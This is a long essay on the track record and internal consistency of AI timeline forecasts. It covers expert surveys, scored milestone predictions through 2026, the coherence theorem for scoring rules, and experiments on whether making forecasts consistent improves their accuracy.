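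Other explanations would mean that the experts' own beliefs are unreliable. Asking for a date encourages the inside view, in which people imagine how their own project will go and usually underestimate how long it will take. Asking about past progress encourages the outside view, which relies on how similar work has gone before. One of the two questions may also be so difficult that the answers to it mean nothing, a possibility Grace lists separately for each question.

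The remaining three explanations would allow one person to give both answers consistently. Experts might expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce human-level AI without help from the slow ones. They might have other reasons to expect faster progress in future. Or they might use "acceleration" in an unusual way. For example, someone might think that the share of the distance covered has doubled every ten years, from 2.5% to 10% over the past twenty. They would report 7.5 percentage points of progress and, if they think of regular doubling as a steady pace, no acceleration. At that pace, AI would cover the remaining 90% in about 33 years, which is what people said when asked directly.

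Grace wanted someone to repeat Hanson's question in a larger survey, and ESPAI later included it. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they started working in it. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 years at the same rate. In the 2023 round, the median projection was 19 years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

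So Hanson's conflict didn't reappear in a survey of thousands, at least not between past progress and HLMI. His small sample may explain the difference, but the field had also changed. Respondents in 2023 had typically worked in their area for only five years, a period of rapid progress, while Hanson had asked about the previous 20 years. The projection is also about single areas, and nobody knows how many must reach human level before AI can do every task, so its close agreement with the HLMI date could be partly luck.

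### A poll with matched answers

In a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, the organiser compared each person's answers with one another, which none of these surveys reported doing. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* asked forum users for their median years for three events: AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts, the singularity, and the world getting "crazy". Voters could define "crazy" for themselves, and suggested definitions included unemployment above 20% in most countries and widespread political unrest.

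The median date by which people expected the world to get crazy was about one year after their median date for expert-level AI. When the organiser compared each person's own two dates, the gap was about three years. This difference doesn't mean that people were inconsistent, because the gap between two medians needn't equal the typical gap between one person's dates.

The one-year figure is also unreliable. The median answer for both events was 2035, and the gap appears only if the AI date is interpolated to about 2034. Voters chose from a fixed list whose options in that range were 2032, 2035, 2037 and 2040, so nobody could express a one-year gap there.

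Even the matched answers can't reveal a contradiction, because neither event requires the other. The organiser expected the world to get crazy six years before expert-level AI, which is consistent. To show that someone has contradicted themselves, researchers need that person's answers about two logically linked events, given at about the same time and under the same assumptions. They also need evidence that the person accepts the link.

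ESPAI's records contain some contradictions that meet this standard. In 2023, 206 people, about 7% of respondents, at least once gave a milestone a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. The team removed 555 of their answers before calculating the results. Many of these contradictions may have come from misunderstanding the question. Someone who enters 20%, 50% and 30% for 10, 20 and 50 years may be dividing 100% among three periods, not realizing that each probability should include the earlier ones.

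The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could extend the test. Everyone who gave a date for FAOL also gave dates for automating two jobs it includes, surgeon and AI researcher. A person who gives FAOL an earlier date than either job, at the same probability, has contradicted themselves.

Testing the gap between HLMI and FAOL would take new data. A future ESPAI could ask a random group to forecast both, in random order, and then ask whether machines that can do every task could do every job. People who say yes but date FAOL later than HLMI would be inconsistent, while those who say no could explain what they think a job involves beyond its tasks. LEAP could use its existing answers to calculate the slowdown that each panelist's forecasts imply, then ask the panelists with the largest slowdowns to explain them.

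## How milestone forecasts compare with what happened

Testing forecasts for accuracy, unlike testing them for consistency, requires waiting to compare them with what happened. The longest such record for AI comes from ESPAI, whose first round is now ten years old.

### ESPAI's 32 milestones

In 2016, ESPAI's respondents predicted when AI would reach 32 narrow milestones, and in 2023 Alexander compared their median dates with what AI could do. By his count, six milestones had arrived early and six were late or overdue, so the forecasts didn't tend to be too early or too late. Respondents had also given the dates by which they thought each milestone had a 10% and a 90% chance of being reached, and only one milestone fell outside that range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2023, and it hadn't.

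This score probably overstates how accurate the respondents were. Fifteen of the 32 medians were exactly 2026, ten years after the survey, and all six milestones that arrived early were among those 15. Many respondents may have said "ten years" simply to mean that a task was hard but possible. The most distant median, 2066 for proving publishable theorems, was also about 40 years too late.

In 2022, AI Impacts asked the same questions again, and few of the respondents had answered before. Their median date for AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series was 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019. In 2021, AI had also learned to classify unfamiliar objects and to write simple sorting programs, but respondents expected both in 2025.

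Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so imagined harder tasks. Alexander checked this by looking at milestones AI reached after the survey closed. ChatGPT came out three months later, and judges ruled that it reached five more milestones, which respondents had placed between 4 and 10 years away. The tasks respondents expected AI to master soonest were also only weakly correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the ones it did master.

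Alexander, writing in 2023, counts nine milestones that arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that arrived late. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024. But eight of the nine came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would have arrived that early.

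Alexander suspects that researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. If essay-writing AI arrives in 2023, someone who always says it is seven years away would be right in 2016 but six years too late in 2022. If the 2022 respondents had put milestones as many years away as the 2016 respondents did, the typical forecast date would have moved six years later, but it moved only three.

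*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compares the answers of 49 people surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance. Researchers' dates for several milestones became earlier, with the date for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moving from 2059 to 2034. Alexander gives 2046 rather than 2059 as the 2016 date for the bestseller, presumably because he combined the answers differently. If so, the analyst's method can change a milestone's "error" by more than a decade.

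### One-year forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey covers only the coming year. The table compares its median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results, as reported by Epoch AI.

| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
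| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, with two almost exact, one too high and two too low. They were easier for anyone who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which happened while the survey was open. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to about 72%, leaving much less progress to predict.

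The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. The organisers caused part of the error by basing their starting figure on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total for December was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the corrected starting figure gives $19 billion, which is still too low.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' danger in each of four areas. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, and raised its rating in the other three. The median forecasts for those three were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their average squared error is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% every time.

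Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from an earlier tournament on risks to humanity's survival, all resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

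### LEAP's experts and the heads of AI companies

Late in 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

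A reader pointed out that when the institute asked for forecasts, the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but only two of them were new to AI models. This makes the jump less dramatic, but the forecast was still inaccurate because it was about the best single model.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a LEAP panelist, collected more cases like this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks four groups by how well they predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table compares some of his results with the forecasts, including one from Murphy and colleagues.

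| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

LEAP's forecasts for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 were also too low.

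Todd's ranking is informal, and he chose the examples. Some of the forecasts are for 2030, so events in 2026 can show that they were too low but not yet that they were too high. Forecasts for dates that have passed are fairer evidence, and not all of them were too low. The AI Digest respondents expected far more public concern than there was. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

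His own forecasts were mostly too low. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, a level AI passed a year earlier. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often aimed between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

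Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders predicted for six months' time took between six and 18 months. Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code roughly fits, since Claude was writing close to that share of Anthropic's code after 14 months.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025, though she too predicted little more than half the actual revenue. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and she has since scored many of them before their deadline.

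Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20, and she added some time in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but she noticed that the model could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. On Planned Obsolescence, she then called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, though she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it.

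She had also named ten tasks, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. In August she scored them on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | 80% task | In August | 20% task | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | Not done |
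| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a crude two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a very good ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

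Cotra judged that AI was becoming able to do such tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. It was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics and roughly on schedule in logistics and video.

The count of finished tasks is weaker evidence that she expected progress to be too slow. If her probabilities were right, AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had completed about three of the easier tasks and at most one of the harder ones. Five tasks are also too few to test an 80% forecast. If the true chance of each was 60%, and the tasks were independent, AI would still complete four or more of them about a third of the time.

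It is still unclear whether AI has completed Cotra's mathematics task, which was to write a paper from scratch. Cotra first counted it as done because AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions by August. Others objected that AI still couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November doesn't settle this. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and released code with no paper to explain it.

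### Grading *AI 2027* by its pace

The AI Futures Project scores its scenario *AI 2027* by pace. A pace of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they take twice as long. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario has AI companies reaching $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication instead of two, which is a pace of about a third.

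In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, though results varied widely between predictions. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 72% to 74.5% by the middle of the year, while the scenario predicted 85%.

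Time horizons grew about as fast as the forecasters' model predicted, at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the forecasters' published graph, which contained an error.

The overall figure also depends on how the graders average. They preferred to average over categories, such as benchmarks and revenue. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The graders raised their own estimate to about 75% in July after getting more data, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%.

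These differences matter because the forecasters use the pace to estimate later dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same stretch would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 90%, it would run from about spring 2027 to spring 2028.

Todd notes that the scenario showed the future the forecasters thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. A pace below 1 therefore doesn't mean that the forecasters were as wrong as the scenario.

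### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median forecasts as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

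AI solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2026, long before most AI researchers expected. Williams reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI solving a problem like these was about 2054. In 2025, Todd himself estimated a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

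The LEAP question, however, is about more than whether a proof exists. Murphy and colleagues set out these terms:

- The Clay Institute must credibly report that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI.
- To decide whether the help was substantial, a panel of five specialists votes on whether AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI.
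- If there is no credible report, the answer is "No".

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require that, before a prize is awarded, at least two years pass after a solution appears in a qualifying outlet and that mathematicians generally accept it. For the one prize awarded so far, the wait was more than seven years. Alpöge released code without a paper, so the two years may not have started. LEAP's terms mention a report of a solution, not a prize, so the institute could settle the question earlier with an announcement. If the institute announces nothing until its procedure is complete, the answer for 2027 will be "No", even though AI helped to solve the problem in 2026.

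Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, had noticed the two-year rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he gave 2% for 2027 because of the rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Other panelists gave low forecasts because they thought AI was nowhere near capable of such work. If the answer for 2027 is "No", a 2% forecast will get the same excellent score for either reason.

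By 2040, the institute will very probably have ruled on at least one of the solutions. If the answer is then "Yes", a forecast of 81% will have a squared error of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% will have one of 0.49. The proofs are already evidence against one common reason for low forecasts, that the current kind of AI couldn't produce the new ideas these problems need.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has stricter terms. An AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge's proof meets neither condition, so two questions with nearly the same title could resolve years apart.

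### What limits these scores

Most of these track records contain fewer independent tests than they appear to. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too, so someone who underestimates one will tend to underestimate the other. If the errors on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, then for measuring a forecaster's average error the questions are worth only

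n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the AI Digest survey's five benchmarks are worth about 1.7 questions, and even a hundred such benchmarks would be worth only two. Todd's misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro came largely from one mistake, his doubt that the faster trend would last. Counting them as two failures exaggerates the evidence against him. Equally, someone who guessed right about that trend could collect a long list of successes from a single good guess.

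People also disagree about what happened. Cotra delegated much of her scoring to two AI models, which gave different verdicts on the birthday party. Fable rated it likely that AI had organised one without anybody publicising it, while Sol rated it unlikely. Benchmark results can be unsettled too. After Epoch AI first published its comparison, the OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a newer model might have scored higher.

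A yes-or-no score can count a nearly correct forecast as a failure. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which someone thinks an event is likely by 7 July, but it happens on 14 July. Most people would call that forecast close. Asking for probabilities over many dates avoids this problem, because the scorer can see how much probability the person gave to the following week.

The questions are also a biased sample of AI progress. Organisers prefer milestones they can measure, and AI developers find it easier to train for tasks with measurable results, so these milestones may arrive sooner than equally important ones that nobody can score. Leading benchmarks also often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. Now that AI scores 94% on FrontierMath, LEAP's question about 2030 can hardly distinguish forecasters who expected rapid progress from those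 who expected far faster progress.

### From near forecasts to the end state

Better milestone forecasts are a reason to trust one person's date for the end state more than another's only if forecasting milestones and forecasting the end state draw on the same skill, the milestones lie on the path to the end state, and the pace of progress persists.

The evidence that forecasting is a single skill is weak. Many superforecasters stayed accurate on geopolitical questions for years, but by Todd's account they were among the worst at predicting AI. Metaculus shows a milder version of this. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved Metaculus questions, which compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. The site's advantage was 1.25 points on all questions but only 0.88 on the 56 about AI, though the AI questions may just have been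 harder.

ESPAI's two rounds also suggest that the researchers' good score in 2016 did not reflect a lasting skill, since a similar group did badly six years later. Company leaders may have an advantage in forecasting the next year or so because they see models before anyone else does, but this early access does little to help them predict which obstacles will remain in 2035.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. The two groups may disagree less about future benchmark scores than about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects human-level AI early, and Erdil, who expects it late. A large part of their disagreement is over how much benchmark progress matters, which can't be settled by scoring their benchmark forecasts.

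Whether reaching a milestone leads to further progress depends on the kind of work. In mathematics, success on tests carried over to research. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath in the same month that OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and solving problems that need new ideas.

AI's performance on tests has been less closely linked to its performance in practical work. By August 2026, AI had achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Cotra knew of no case in which it had organised a wedding, and she blamed its poor reliability and judgement. In 2025, AI's time horizons grew about as fast as the AI Futures Project's model predicted, but the speed-up it gave to AI research fell well behind the prediction. At the end of that year, the forecasters estimated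 that the speed-up was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. A likely reason, according to Epoch AI, is that RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback and involve little work in parallel, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone forecast, which suggests that customers found AI more useful than forecasters had expected from its benchmark scores. But people will pay for an assistant that still needs supervision, so high revenue doesn't show that AI is close to doing whole jobs.

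Progress on Cotra's ten tasks was faster than expected, but she didn't automatically raise her forecasts for more extreme milestones. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and in August she was still thinking about what her results implied for such forecasts. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. People she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic.

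Even when milestones lie on the path, the pace may change. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the growth of computing power and research staff to slow. Their estimate for the period from automated coding to superintelligence was late 2027 to mid-2029, but became mid-2028 to mid-2030 when they allowed for this slowdown. That adjustment is larger than many of the errors they were grading. AI that speeds up its own development could instead make the dates earlier.

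The size of the correction also depends on how much of the remaining work resembles the milestones. Suppose a forecaster expects the end state in ten years, and software milestones arrive 1.4 times as fast as she predicted. If all the remaining work speeds up by the same factor, the wait falls to about seven years. But if five of those years are for building and testing robots, and only the other work speeds up, the wait is still more than eight and a half years.

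## Whether removing contradictions makes forecasts more accurate

If removing contradictions made forecasts more accurate, people could improve their timelines without waiting to see what happens. A theorem guarantees a small improvement. In experiments, people and AI systems with more consistent forecasts have usually been more accurate, but making an existing set of forecasts consistent has brought smaller and less reliable gains.

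### The coherence theorem

Priya, the robotics engineer, gave AI a 30% chance of being able to wire a new house by the end of 2036. Suppose she also gives it a 50% chance of being able to do every human job by then, which contradicts her first answer.

The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors of Priya's two forecasts, so a lower score is better. If neither milestone arrives by the end of 2036, she scores 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. The table compares her score with those of three consistent pairs of forecasts.

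| What AI can do by the end of 2036 | Priya's 30% and 50% | Both 40% | Both 50% | Both 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Wire a house only | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Moving both forecasts to 40% improves her score whatever happens. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove that for every contradictory set of forecasts, there is a consistent set that scores better whatever happens. De Finetti had already proved this for squared error. Researchers in this field call consistent forecasts "coherent". According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), de Finetti used "coherence" in two senses: nobody can make a Dutch book against the forecaster, and no other set of forecasts is certain to get a better Brier score.

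Predd and colleagues extended the theorem to every continuous scoring rule that is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that the theorem holds under a weaker condition than continuity.

Each pair of forecasts can be plotted as a point, with the chance of house wiring on the horizontal axis and the chance of every job on the vertical. The three possible outcomes are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the consistent forecasts fill the triangle between them. Priya's point, (0.3, 0.5), is outside the triangle, and the nearest point in it is (0.4, 0.4). Moving there brings her forecast closer to all three corners. Her Brier score is the squared distance to the corner for the outcome that occurs, so the move improves her score in every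 case.

The guaranteed improvement is the square of the distance moved, which for Priya is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. In general, if two forecasts conflict by a gap g, the guaranteed improvement is g²/2. Removing a conflict of five percentage points therefore guarantees an improvement of only about 0.001.

The nearest consistent forecast also depends on the scoring rule. If someone gives 1% to a milestone and 11% to an end state that requires it, the nearest consistent forecast under squared error is 6% for both. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it is about 3.4% for both. The choice of rule matters most for the small probabilities that people give to early dates.

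### What the theorem leaves open

Very few consistent forecasts come with this guarantee. If Priya gives both milestones the same probability, her score is certain to improve only if that probability is between about 39% and 41%. Moving both to 50% is also consistent, but it gives her a worse score if neither milestone arrives (0.50 instead of 0.34). Moving both to 30% makes her score much worse if both arrive. The contradiction shows that at least one of her answers is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

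*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Averaging moves both forecasts to 45%. If the right probabilities were 50% and 40%, averaging improves both forecasts. If they were 40% and 30%, averaging makes the first forecast worse, because it was already exactly right.

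The guarantee also covers only the total score, so it doesn't apply to someone who cares only about the end state. When Priya lowers her end-state forecast (every human job) from 50% to 40%, its squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16 if the end state doesn't arrive by the end of 2036, but rises from 0.25 to 0.36 if it does.

The theorem also doesn't rank different forecasters. Someone who gives both milestones a 90% chance is consistent but scores 1.62 if neither arrives, almost five times Priya's 0.34.

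### Giving coherent people more weight

The coherence of a person's probabilities may still indicate how much they know. Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, ran two experiments in which 58 psychology students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. For example, they judged how likely it was that the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, was not Armstrong, was Buzz Aldrin, and was either Armstrong or Aldrin. The researchers adjusted each student's answers to make them coherent, then averaged the adjusted answers across students, giving more weight to students whose answers had needed less adjustment. This weighted average was up to 30% more accurate than a simple average.

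In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed the data to separate the effect of weighting from the effect of adjustment. They adjusted everyone's answers first, then compared weighted and unweighted averages in simulated groups of students. Weighting alone reduced the average error by up to 21.4%.

Relying on coherence worked better when students judged the four statements with all the other topics in between than when they judged them one after another. Collins and colleagues explain that someone who knows Armstrong was first will give matching answers whenever anyone asks, but a guesser has to remember the earlier guess. When the statements come together, the guesser can easily make the numbers fit, so you can no longer tell from coherence who knows the answer.

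Coherence on the other 59 topics predicted accuracy much less well. Weighting students by it improved accuracy slightly and unevenly when the statements were far apart, and hardly at all when they were together. The method was therefore mostly useful for identifying people who knew the particular fact, and much less useful for identifying good judges in general.

Giving more weight to coherent forecasters can also favor people who are coherent for a bad reason. Anyone who gives 50% to both a statement and its opposite is coherent without knowing anything. Collins and colleagues found this problem in data from 2,858 people who had calculated probabilities about two fictional species of turtle. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38%, because both coherence and accuracy depended on doing the same calculation correctly. But with very heavy weighting, some results got worse as the simulated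 groups grew from 25 people to 100. Larger groups were more likely to include one of the four people who had answered 50% to everything. People who are certain of something false can cause the same problem.

AI timelines differ from these tasks because nobody already knows the date of the end state, as some students knew about Armstrong, and nobody can calculate it from given statistics. A forecaster whose answers still match when an interviewer spaces out the questions probably has a settled view, but that view could still be wrong.

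Elections are a closer comparison, because people forecast them without knowing the result. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* describes a test on nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, made by roughly 16,000 people. Giving more weight to coherent people produced significantly more accurate forecasts than making the forecasts coherent without weighting. However, those forecasters could use polls and many earlier elections.

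### Coherence as a forecasting skill

Early studies found no consistent link between people's coherence and their accuracy. Collins and colleagues argue that those studies were too small to detect one and measured the two in incompatible ways.

Later work did find a link between coherence and accuracy. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduced a questionnaire on the rules of probability, including the rule that an event can't become less likely as its deadline moves later. In three forecasting tournaments with rewards, people who scored higher on the questionnaire were more accurate. These scores explained accuracy better than any other personal measure in the study. Among 243 users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, Ho and Budescu (2020) report a correlation of −0.41 between coherence scores and forecasting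 error, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation in error.

Past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than coherence does, according to Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*. Organisers can wait for a track record when questions resolve in a few months. Nobody has a track record on human-level AI, so a coherence test is more attractive there.

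However, a correlation between coherence and accuracy across people doesn't show that making one person more coherent would make them more accurate. People who understand probability may also read more widely or change their minds more readily. Fixing three contradictions with an interviewer's help doesn't give someone those habits.

### Repairing the forecasts of AI systems

AI forecasters allow a more direct test, because researchers can repair thousands of their forecasts and compare the scores before and after.

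Paleka and colleagues first compared different models and found that those that broke the rules of probability less were generally more accurate on questions that resolved in mid-2024. The correlation between overall inconsistency and error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. Violations of the product rule for conditional forecasts had one of the strongest correlations with error, at 0.69 to 0.92. The correlation was much weaker for the rule that Priya broke, at 0.21 to 0.52. The researchers point out that more capable models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

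They then tried repairing the forecasts of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each question, their program wrote logically related questions, collected the model's answers and adjusted them to be more consistent. The repaired forecasts less often broke the rule used to repair them, but they weren't reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a better total score across a set of related questions but not a better answer to any particular one.

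A broader kind of repair had slightly better results. For *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, the forecasting company FutureSearch tested nine AI agents on 1,430 questions. A reviewing model looked for tensions as well as contradictions. For example, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Those numbers are logically possible, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria.

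The agents whose forecasts needed the least repair were usually the most accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Repair improved the average Brier score of each of the nine agents by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and the improvement was statistically significant for four. The least consistent agents tended to improve most. But the reviewing model also used its own estimates of how likely events were, so the gains may come partly from adding a second set of estimates.

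The experiment by Yuan and colleagues better separates these causes. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast 1,587 questions, along with about six related questions for each. The researchers then tried several ways to improve the original forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% |
| Give GPT-5.1 the questions, forecasts and rules, and ask it to reconcile them | +4.0% |
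| Average ten separate forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |
| Train a small model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| The same with the reasoning, but without training for consistency | −9.7% |
| The same, with ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from giving the trained model the reasoning behind the forecasts. When it was given only the numbers, its forecasts were no more accurate than those produced by moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set. Training for consistency did not measurably improve accuracy, and neither did giving the model related questions instead of ten attempts at the same one. GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction when asked to reconcile the numbers, but its forecasts became less accurate.

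### From short questions to AI timelines

FutureSearch argues that consistency is the best signal available for forecasts that won't resolve for decades, because it can be tested before the outcome is known. But the evidence that consistent forecasters are more accurate comes from questions that resolved sooner, and the link may be weaker over decades.

The company also argues that reasonable forecasts can be consistent but wrong only if their errors are coordinated, which it thinks is hard to achieve. That seems plausible for questions about separate countries or companies. But errors in an AI timeline can easily be coordinated, because a single mistaken assumption about the pace of progress affects every date. For example, someone who expects each milestone ten years too early may never contradict themselves.

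*Probability Contracts* (2026) measures this shared error separately from the disagreement among a language model's answers, using test problems whose probabilities a computer can calculate exactly. For AI timelines, only later events can reveal the shared error.

Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so researchers will eventually be able to compare consistency with accuracy over several years. Analysts could also test AI forecasts specifically by using ESPAI's public answers to check whether respondents who contradicted themselves made worse forecasts for the milestones that AI has since reached.

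### Asking people to reconcile their answers

Pointing out a contradiction may help someone find a mistake, such as a misread definition or an old number they never revisited. Priya may also have used different evidence for each forecast. Her 30% might reflect what she knows about robot hands and building sites, while her 50% reflects the recent speed of AI research. Considering both sets of evidence together could improve both forecasts. Yuan and colleagues add that contradictory forecasts are of little use to decision-makers, which is a reason to reconcile them even if accuracy stays the same.

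She might change her better-informed answer to fit the worse one. If her 30% comes from years of work with robots and her 50% from a headline, moving both to 40% worsens the forecast she knew most about. People under pressure to be consistent may also look for numbers that fit instead of thinking again about the milestones. GPT-5.1 scored worse after reconciling its numbers, which is a reason for caution, though people may respond differently.

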